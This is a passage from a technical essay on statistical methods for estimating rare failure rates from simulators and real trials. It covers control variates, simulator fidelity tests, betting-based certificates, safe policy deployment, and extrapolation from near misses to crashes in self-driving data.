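p_sim(1 − p_sim)/m + Var(d)/n

More simulator runs reduce only the first term. To see what determines the second, let a be the share of cases with an incident only in reality, b the share with one only in the simulator, and c the share with one in both. Then

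Var(d) = a + b − (a − b)²

Let a be the probability that a case produces an incident only in reality, b only in the simulator, and c in both. With n real trials and no simulator, the estimated incident rate has variance (a + c)(1 − a − c)/n. The squared terms hardly matter when incidents are uncommon, so pairing each real trial with a simulation of the same case reduces the variance if a + b < a + c, or b < c. This requires more than half of the simulated incidents to also happen in reality, in the same cases.

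The table applies this to a system with a real incident rate of 3.5% and a simulated rate of 3%, assuming unlimited simulator runs. The last two columns give the number of real tests needed for a given precision, as a multiple of the number needed without a simulator.

| Incident in both | Only in reality | Only in the simulator | Real tests, simple correction | Real tests, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
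| 2.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 1.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.04 | 0.80 |
| 0.1% | 3.4% | 2.9% | 1.86 | 1.00 |

The overall rates are the same in every row, but the simple correction more than halves the testing in the top row and nearly doubles it in the bottom one, where the simulator has its incidents in the wrong cases. The last column multiplies the simulated outcomes by a weight λ:

p̂ = (real mean) + λ · (p̂_sim − simulated mean in the pairs)

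In this method, which statisticians call control variates, setting λ to 1 gives the simple correction. The best λ is the covariance of the real and simulated outcomes divided by the variance of the simulated ones. With that λ, the variance is 1 − ρ² times the original, where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes in a pair.

According to Chen and Weng, the robotics method SureSim estimates this kind of correction from matched pairs of real and simulated trials, and it works best when the difference between real and simulated outcomes is nearly constant. They warn that such pairs can be hard to obtain, or impossible if real cases can't be reliably recreated in the simulator.

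Randomness causes another difficulty for language models, because the same query can get a harmful answer one time and a safe one the next. Suppose every dangerous query produces a harmful answer 10% of the time, and the simulator is perfect. Only a tenth of the simulated incidents will recur in the paired real run, so the simple correction needs about 1.8 times as many real tests as using no simulator. Running each case many times in the simulator and using the average as its prediction reduces the number of real tests needed, but to only about 10% fewer than using no simulator.

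### When the pairs contain no incidents

Suppose the simulated rate is 1 in 100,000 and 1,000 pairs of real and simulated trials all agree. The estimated correction and its estimated variance are then both zero, so the usual formula would imply that the simulator is exactly right. The true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, by the rule of three. If every disagreement were a real incident that the simulator missed, the real rate would be about 300 times the simulated rate.

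The simulator does not improve the limit here. At a simulated rate this low, 1,000 agreeing pairs almost certainly contain no incidents, and 1,000 real trials without an incident would give the same limit of 3 in 1,000 on their own. Reducing the possible error to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 pairs without a disagreement.

Testers can save effort by running real trials of only the cases in which the simulator produces an incident, but this corrects only for false alarms. If 40 out of 50 such cases also end in an incident on a test track, about 80% of the simulated incidents are genuine, with a 95% interval from roughly 67% to 89%. These tests provide no information about the other 99.999% of cases, where any incidents that the simulator misses must occur. The correction can therefore lower the simulated rate but never raise it, so it can't fix an underestimate, which is the more dangerous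 error.

### A fidelity test for driving simulators

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, propose a test that doesn't require pairs. They estimate the failure rate per driving scenario separately on the road and in the simulator, and they accept the simulator if

P(|simulated estimate − real estimate| < ε) > 1 − α

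where the developer chooses the tolerance ε and the error probability α in advance. The difference between the estimates combines the simulator's own bias with sampling error from both the simulation and the road test.

Their example uses invented numbers, with a near miss as the "failure", a tolerance of two percentage points and an α of 5%:

| Stage | Near misses | Rate | Probability that the estimates are within tolerance |
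|---|---|---|---|
| Road scenarios | 17 in 500 | 3.40% | – |
| Simulation | 45 in 2,000 | 2.25% | 83%, rejected |
| Simulation with more runs | 102 in 4,000 | 2.55% | 91%, rejected |
| Improved simulator | 58 in 2,000 | 2.90% | just over 95%, accepted |

The increase from 83% to 91% came mostly from the higher simulated rate in the larger sample. If the rate had stayed at 2.25%, doubling the runs would have raised the probability only to 84%, and unlimited runs only to 85%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 road scenarios.

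After accepting the simulator, the developer runs 50,000 scenarios and gets 1,415 near misses, a rate of 2.83% with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. Zhao and colleagues state that this interval is for the simulated rate. It doesn't contain the 3.4% measured on the road, and estimating the real rate from both sources requires further modelling.

The simplest correction adds the measured gap of 0.5 percentage points to the simulated rate of 2.83%. But the gap has a standard error of 0.89 points, so the corrected interval runs from about 1.6% to 5.1%, compared with 1.8% to 5.0% from the road scenarios alone. When the simulated and road runs aren't paired, this correction replaces the simulator's error with the road test's sampling error, so the 50,000 simulated runs don't improve the estimate.

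The procedure also lets a developer who fails the test adjust the simulator and compare it with the same 500 road scenarios again. After several rounds, the simulator may be fitted to chance features of those scenarios. However, Zhao and colleagues require the developer to repeat the comparison with new data after deployment, which would eventually reveal the overfitting.

A near miss that occurs in 3% of scenarios isn't rare. If the real rate is 1 in 100,000, then 500 road scenarios will almost certainly contain no failures, and a simulator that produces none will pass the check whatever the tolerance. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that the normal approximation they use breaks down for rare failures and that relative error often matters more than absolute error. To check a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within half its value, with 95% confidence, a developer would need about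 1.5 million road scenarios even if the simulator had no sampling error.

Two simulators with the same overall failure rate can also differ in which failures they find. Zhao and colleagues consider missed hazards far worse than false alarms, but their test weights both kinds of error equally.

### "No worse than" reasoning

For a safety claim, it is enough to show that the real failure rate is no higher than the simulated one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a future Bayesian version of their test could give, for example, a 95% probability that reality is no worse than the simulator. Existing statistical models for "no worse than" claims could then combine that probability with real trials.

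One way to use real trials to correct or bound a simulated failure rate is conservative Bayesian inference. The analyst considers all priors that fit some partial knowledge and reports the most pessimistic posterior they produce, as in the earlier search for the worst sceptical prior.

Suppose the simulated rate is 1 in 100,000, there is a 95% probability that the real rate is no higher, and the developer wants to show that it is below 1 in 10,000. The most pessimistic prior puts 95% of its weight on exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other 5% just above 1 in 10,000. A system at the lower rate has a 90% chance of completing 10,000 trials without a failure, and one at the higher rate has a 37% chance. After 10,000 clean trials, the probability that the system exceeds the limit is

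0.05 · 0.37 / (0.05 · 0.37 + 0.95 · 0.90) ≈ 2.1%

Supporting the limit with similar confidence from real trials alone would take about 38,700 trials without a failure, so the claim about the simulator replaces nearly three quarters of the testing. That saving depends on the initial 95% confidence in the claim. If the initial doubt is 20% instead of 5%, the final doubt is still about 9%.

The failures are too rare for the 95% to come from comparing outcomes. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the quality of the simulator's physical models and development, as well as on statistical evidence. OpenAI's record is a reason for caution, because for GPT-5.4 a claim that reality was no worse than the simulation would have been wrong in at least half of the 20 categories, and a claim that it was no more than three times worse would have been wrong in three. A developer could make such a claim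 more credible by building a deliberately pessimistic simulator, for example one in which hazards are more common than on real roads.

### Certificates from bets

Chen and Weng's method uses a simulator to help produce a certificate, an interval that contains the real average performance with a stated probability. The interval is valid for any simulator, but an accurate simulator can make it narrower.

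The method tests every possible value of the real average by betting against it. The bets are purely mathematical, and "wealth" is a running measure of the evidence against a value. To test a candidate value μ for a score between 0 and 1:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Before each real trial, choose a stake λ. A positive stake is a bet that the outcome will be above μ, and a negative one is a bet that it will be below.
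3. Run the trial, observe the outcome y, and multiply the wealth by 1 + λ(y − μ).
4. Reject μ if the wealth ever reaches 20.

The certificate is the interval spanned by the values of μ that the method does not reject. If μ is the true average, then y − μ is zero on average, so the expected wealth stays at 1 whatever the stake. Ville's inequality then implies that the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, the level at which the method rejects μ. This bound holds even if the tester checks the interval after every trial and stops when it is narrow enough, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval.

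The simulators only influence the stakes. Each simulator supplies a mean and a variance for the score, and the method combines them into weighted averages m and v. The stake is

λ = κ(m − μ) / [v + (m − μ)²]

where κ, between 0 and 1, sets how aggressive the bets are. After each real trial, the method gives more weight to the simulators whose predictions fitted the outcome better. Since it sets the stake before it sees the outcome, the expected wealth at the true average is still 1, even if every simulator is wrong.

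A poor simulator increases the number of real trials needed. Suppose the candidate failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and no trial fails. With the largest negative stake allowed, the wealth grows by about 0.1% per trial and reaches 2.7 after 1,000 trials. But if the only simulator predicts a failure rate of 1%, the formula gives a positive stake of 0.90, which is the wrong direction, and the wealth falls to about 0.41. If one of several simulators predicts a low rate, the weight gradually shifts to it.

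Large stakes are risky even when the simulator is good. At the largest negative stake, a single failure would reduce the wealth to zero, and the method could never reject the candidate value being tested. Chen and Weng therefore keep the stakes slightly below the maximum size.

For a clean record, this limit also determines the best result that any simulator can achieve. The wealth can grow by at most a factor of 1/(1 − μ) per clean trial, so reaching 20 takes at least

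ln 20 / [−ln(1 − μ)] ≈ 3/μ

trials. This is the rule of three again. A perfect simulator can't certify a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 with fewer than about 300,000 clean real trials, because all the evidence comes from the real outcomes.

### How well the certificates worked

Chen and Weng tested the method on artificial distributions and on three robots. One was a humanoid that followed joystick commands. The other two were a wheeled robot that inserted a peg and a four-legged robot pushed by a pendulum, and for these they replayed the results of earlier physical tests.

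Averaged over these tasks, the certificates were 51.6% narrower than those from nine other methods. The advantage was about 10% with up to 10 real trials and 32% with up to 30. The average pools all nine methods, so it doesn't separate the gain from the simulators from the gain from betting. Student's t-test sometimes gave narrower intervals, but they contained the true value less often than they should have.

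For the two replayed tests, the "simulators" were artificial probability distributions covering a wide range of means and variances. None of them modelled the robot, and the method learned which ones fitted. For the humanoid, three versions of a physical simulation did about as well as much larger sets of artificial distributions, and narrowed the interval faster at the start. A set of seven deliberately biased distributions still gave certificates 22.9% narrower on average. The spread around that average was 60 percentage points, so the biased set must have made the certificate wider in some comparisons.

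Most of these tasks measured common outcomes, such as tracking error or search time, and none measured a failure rate near 1 in 100,000. Chen and Weng also derive an upper bound on how much wealth can be lost by betting with a flawed set of simulators instead of placing ideal bets. The bound grows quickly as the variance of the score falls. For rare incidents, the variance is close to the incident rate, so the bound is too loose to be useful.

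*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) presents an earlier version of the idea, which uses the bets as weights in an average of the real outcomes. The weighted average is more accurate than a plain one only if the weights reduce the variance by more than the square of the bias they introduce. The method gives an estimate without an interval, and that estimate is zero when none of the real trials fail, so it can't bound a rare failure rate.

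### Testing a new policy on old data

Real trials of an untested system may be dangerous. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, avoid them by applying bets to records of the system already in use. Their method, Dejavu, treats unsafe behaviour as a cost. A developer trains a new policy (the rules by which an agent chooses its actions) in a simulator and wants to know whether its average cost in the real environment is below a set limit.

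Dejavu reweights recorded runs of the current, safe policy by importance sampling. If the new policy would have taken the recorded actions with twice the probability, their costs count double. Dejavu then uses a betting method to calculate an upper bound on the new policy's average cost, and the developer deploys the policy only if that bound is below the allowed cost. The simulator again affects only the amount of data needed. A policy from a poor simulator is likely to have a real cost close to or above the allowed cost, so it needs more data to pass or doesn't pass.

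A developer who tests many policies will eventually approve an unsafe one if each test has a 5% error rate. Dejavu avoids this by splitting a single error budget into shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. The experiments' settings capped the probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy at 10%, including 2.5% for the starting policy.

Tangri and Calliess did 20 training runs on each of three benchmarks, using training simulators that were deliberately too optimistic. Dejavu stayed within its safety guarantee on all three benchmarks and earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe. A method that trained directly in the production environment earned the most reward but often broke the cost limit. The production environments were also software, so the experiments didn't test Dejavu on a physical system.

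The guarantee assumes independent runs, an environment that doesn't change, and a known maximum for the importance weights. If the true weights exceed that maximum, the method cuts them off and may underestimate the loss of a policy that favours actions the old policy rarely took.

Dejavu needs even more data than the rule of three for rare failures, because it caps its bets at half the usual maximum. To show with 95% confidence that a policy's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, Dejavu's formula requires at least 60,000 recorded runs on average, even if the policy never fails, compared with 30,000 for the rule of three.

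### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

One can also fit a tail model to near misses in real trials and extrapolate to the severity at which a crash occurs.

In *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety*, Anis, Li and colleagues (2024) used sensor data that Waymo's self-driving cars recorded in 2019. They measured the time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would touch if both kept their current steering and acceleration. For each pair of vehicles on a collision course, they took the shortest time within a 20-second recording and kept times between 0.1 and 3 seconds. This gave 422 near misses at six sites in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, with 45 to 108 at each.

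They reversed the sign of the times, so that larger values were more dangerous, and fitted GEV distributions. A crash corresponds to a time of zero, so its probability for each pair is

P(crash) = 1 − exp{ −[1 − ξμ/τ]^(−1/ξ) }

Adding these probabilities over all the pairs gives an expected number of crashes, which Anis and colleagues scale up to a year.

Models in which the location and scale depend on the vehicles' speeds and accelerations fitted the near misses better than models with constant parameters. The best version also let the parameters differ between sites. The table gives the crash probabilities implied by three of the published parameter sets. The bottom row assumes average speeds and accelerations. It also assumes that both enter the model as differences from their averages, which the fitted location suggests.

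| Model | Shape ξ | Implied crash probability per pair |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, constant parameters | 0.30 | 3.4% |
| Phoenix, constant parameters | −0.55 | 0.05% |
| Phoenix, with speeds and accelerations | 0.015 | 7.7% |

The two Phoenix models give crash probabilities that differ by a factor of about 160 for the same 106 near misses. The uncertainty within one model is just as large. For Phoenix with constant parameters, the 95% interval for ξ runs from −0.68 to −0.42. With the other parameters held at their estimates, the probability that a near miss is a crash ranges from zero at the lower end to 3.5% at the upper end.

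The higher probabilities are hard to believe. The San Francisco model implies about five crashes among 153 near misses that were typically about two seconds from a collision. The recorded times can't show whether these probabilities are right, because the analysis excluded anything below 0.1 seconds and would have dropped an actual crash. The measure of fit used only near misses, so the model that fits them best isn't necessarily the best for crashes.

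The choice of blocks also weakens the theoretical case for the GEV, because each block is a series of up to 200 successive measurements from a single encounter, and these measurements are far from independent.

### Whether near misses and crashes share causes

Extrapolating from near misses to a crash rate assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. One reason to doubt this is that somebody brakes or swerves in most near misses, while a crash may happen because a driver was asleep or looking at a phone and didn't react. Time to collision doesn't capture this difference, because it is calculated as if nobody brakes or swerves.

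Suppose inattentive drivers account for 1 in 10,000 near misses and crash half the time. They cause at least 1 crash per 20,000 near misses, but a sample of 422 near misses has only a 4% chance of including any of them. Without them, the tail would be fitted only to attentive drivers, and its estimate could be far too low. A tail model may also overestimate the crash rate in dense city traffic, where alert drivers routinely pass close to each other at low speed.

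In the position paper *Simulating the Unseen*, which shares three authors with the Waymo study, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue that near-miss measures can reliably rank events by severity but can't reliably estimate absolute risk. They note that many encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely, and that researchers disagree on which threshold signals danger. In their view, tail models don't resolve this ambiguity because they rely on strong assumptions about the tail's shape that are hard to verify. They don't test these arguments experimentally, but the Phoenix results illustrate the one about the tail's shape.

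An analyst could test the assumption in several ways:

- Compare the types of near misses and crashes. If most near misses are rear-end conflicts but most serious crashes happen at junctions, one tail can't describe both.
- Fit the model only to milder near misses and predict how many severe ones occurred. A failure would count strongly against the model, but a success would support it only up to the severity observed.
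- Check whether changes that reduce near misses, such as a new junction layout, reduce crashes by a similar proportion.

Testing against crash records has its own bias. *Simulating the Unseen* cites estimates that police reports miss 30% to 40% of minor or non-injury crashes. A model that predicted the true number of these crashes would seem to overestimate it by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7.

The same assumption matters for the driving-simulator test, which compared near misses rather than crashes. Even if the simulator has the right rate of near misses, its crash rate will be wrong if the share of near misses that end in a crash differs from the real one. A developer who only wants to compare two versions of a system needs the weaker assumption that this share is the same for both versions. That assumption could still fail if the new version brakes later but more reliably, because it would have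 more near misses and fewer crashes.
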